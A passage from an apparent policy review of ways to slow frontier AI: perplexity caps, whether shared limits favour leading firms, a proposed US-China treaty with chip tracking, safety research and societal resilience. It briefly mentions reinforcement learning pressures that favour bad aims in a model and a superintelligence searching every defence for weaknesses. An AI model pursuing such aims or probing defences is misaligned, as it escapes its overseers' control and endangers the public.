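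Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, for instance through reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from teaching models to reason. Scores also vary with the data and how a developer divides text into pieces, so they are hard to compare between companies.

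Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a perplexity cap could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, general ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35–75%. If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, especially once companies have only the later stages of training left to improve. Kaplan expects a cap to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which would further weaken its effect.

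Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that perplexity is a natural measure to set limits around. Perplexity can reflect better training methods, which a limit on computing power can miss. A company that adopted a perplexity limit without its competitors would face the same disadvantage as in any other unilateral slowdown.

### Whether common limits protect the leading companies

Critics of a coordinated slowdown suspect that it mainly protects the profits of the leading companies. Competition forces these companies to spend heavily on research. If they all agree to spend less, none loses customers to the others, and audits and licences may keep newcomers out. The proposals offer some support for this suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. In Larsen and Dean's slower scenario, the share of computing power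 used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, so companies would have far more to sell.

A cartel, however, usually makes money by selling less at a higher price. Companies that moved chips from research to serving customers would sell more, which should push prices down, though customers would wait longer for better models. A limit on the frontier also leaves companies behind it free to catch up, which shrinks the leaders' advantage.

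The form of the limit therefore matters to newcomers. Suppose one company has ten times as many chips as another. If both may use 15% of their chips for capability research, the larger one still has ten times as much computing power for it. A fixed ceiling that only the larger company could reach would narrow the gap. Audits would widen it, since their cost is a greater burden for a small company. Westover warns that vague safety cases could also let regulators treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

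Another test is what else a company asks for in the law. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. A company trying to shield itself would be more likely to ask for the opposite. OpenAI's proposals from earlier in the year are easier to criticize. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), they describe preemption, which stops states from making their own rules, in much more detail than how to measure danger or who should assess it.

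A rule can be useful even if it serves a company's own interests. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the same rule can benefit firms and make the race safer. A rule that is profitable for companies may also last longer, since they have less reason to evade it.

### An agreement between countries

American laws cannot stop a Chinese company from continuing to develop AI, and without an agreement with China, the American lead is too short for the slowdown Lifland wants. Amodei also wants talks with China but would keep restricting its access to advanced chips in the meantime. He welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House set up with China in September 2026. The hotline may help the two governments in an emergency, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

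Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger of superintelligence, published a much stricter draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how they were used.

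The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Without that ban, the limit on training would weaken every year as methods improved. If better methods doubled what a developer could do with the same chips each year, a training run of the permitted size could achieve eight times as much after three years. The researchers thought the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

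Whether governments would want such an agreement depends partly on how they weigh the harm of a catastrophe against the value of winning, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues. They would also need to be confident that they could find hidden data centres. Westover proposes that the United States sabotage China's AI development if talks fail, to gain more time for safety work. Sabotage could provoke retaliation and destroy the trust needed for a later agreement.

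A country can prepare for a treaty on its own. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States begin with limits at home and then try to extend them abroad. Auditing its own companies' chips would also let it test some of the methods a treaty would require. Westover would start early because a last-minute agreement would be hard to reach.

### Faster safety research and a more resilient society

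A developer can make AI safer without slowing down much. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses only 4% of its computing power for safety and other non-capability research. If it moved four percentage points from capability research to safety, it could at least double its safety research. Its capability progress would slow by only about 3%, according to the formula Tadepalli used.

One company can begin this alone, and its rivals can use whatever it publishes. Rivals can also do the work together. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic worked with Apollo Research and another safety organisation to develop a way to measure why certain traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. If developers know which pressures in training favour bad aims, they can try to remove them. But safer methods may encourage companies to go faster, which in Gan's model cancels part of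 the benefit. Researchers may also need years to solve some problems, however many chips they have.

Other proposals aim to limit the harm that a dangerous AI could do. Anthropic has called for public and private investment that would make biological attacks and cyberattacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". Such defences also work against foreign models and open-weight models that can't be withdrawn once released. A hospital or a software company can improve its own security, but Anthropic argues that protecting a whole society requires governments, industry and civil society to work together.

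In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focus on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. They also think institutions need reform. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this must lead to superintelligence.

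How far resilience can replace a slowdown depends on the kind of catastrophe. Secure software and fast vaccine production would help against people using AI as a weapon, but probably much less against a superintelligence that could look for weaknesses in every defence at once. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have more reason to want a slowdown as well.

A slowdown could also give defenders time to prepare. Leicht warns that security teams may still be struggling with the effects of Anthropic's Mythos model when an open-weight equivalent arrives. If only Anthropic slowed its work on its next model, that equivalent could still arrive on schedule. Security teams would have longer to prepare if the developers of open-weight models slowed down too.
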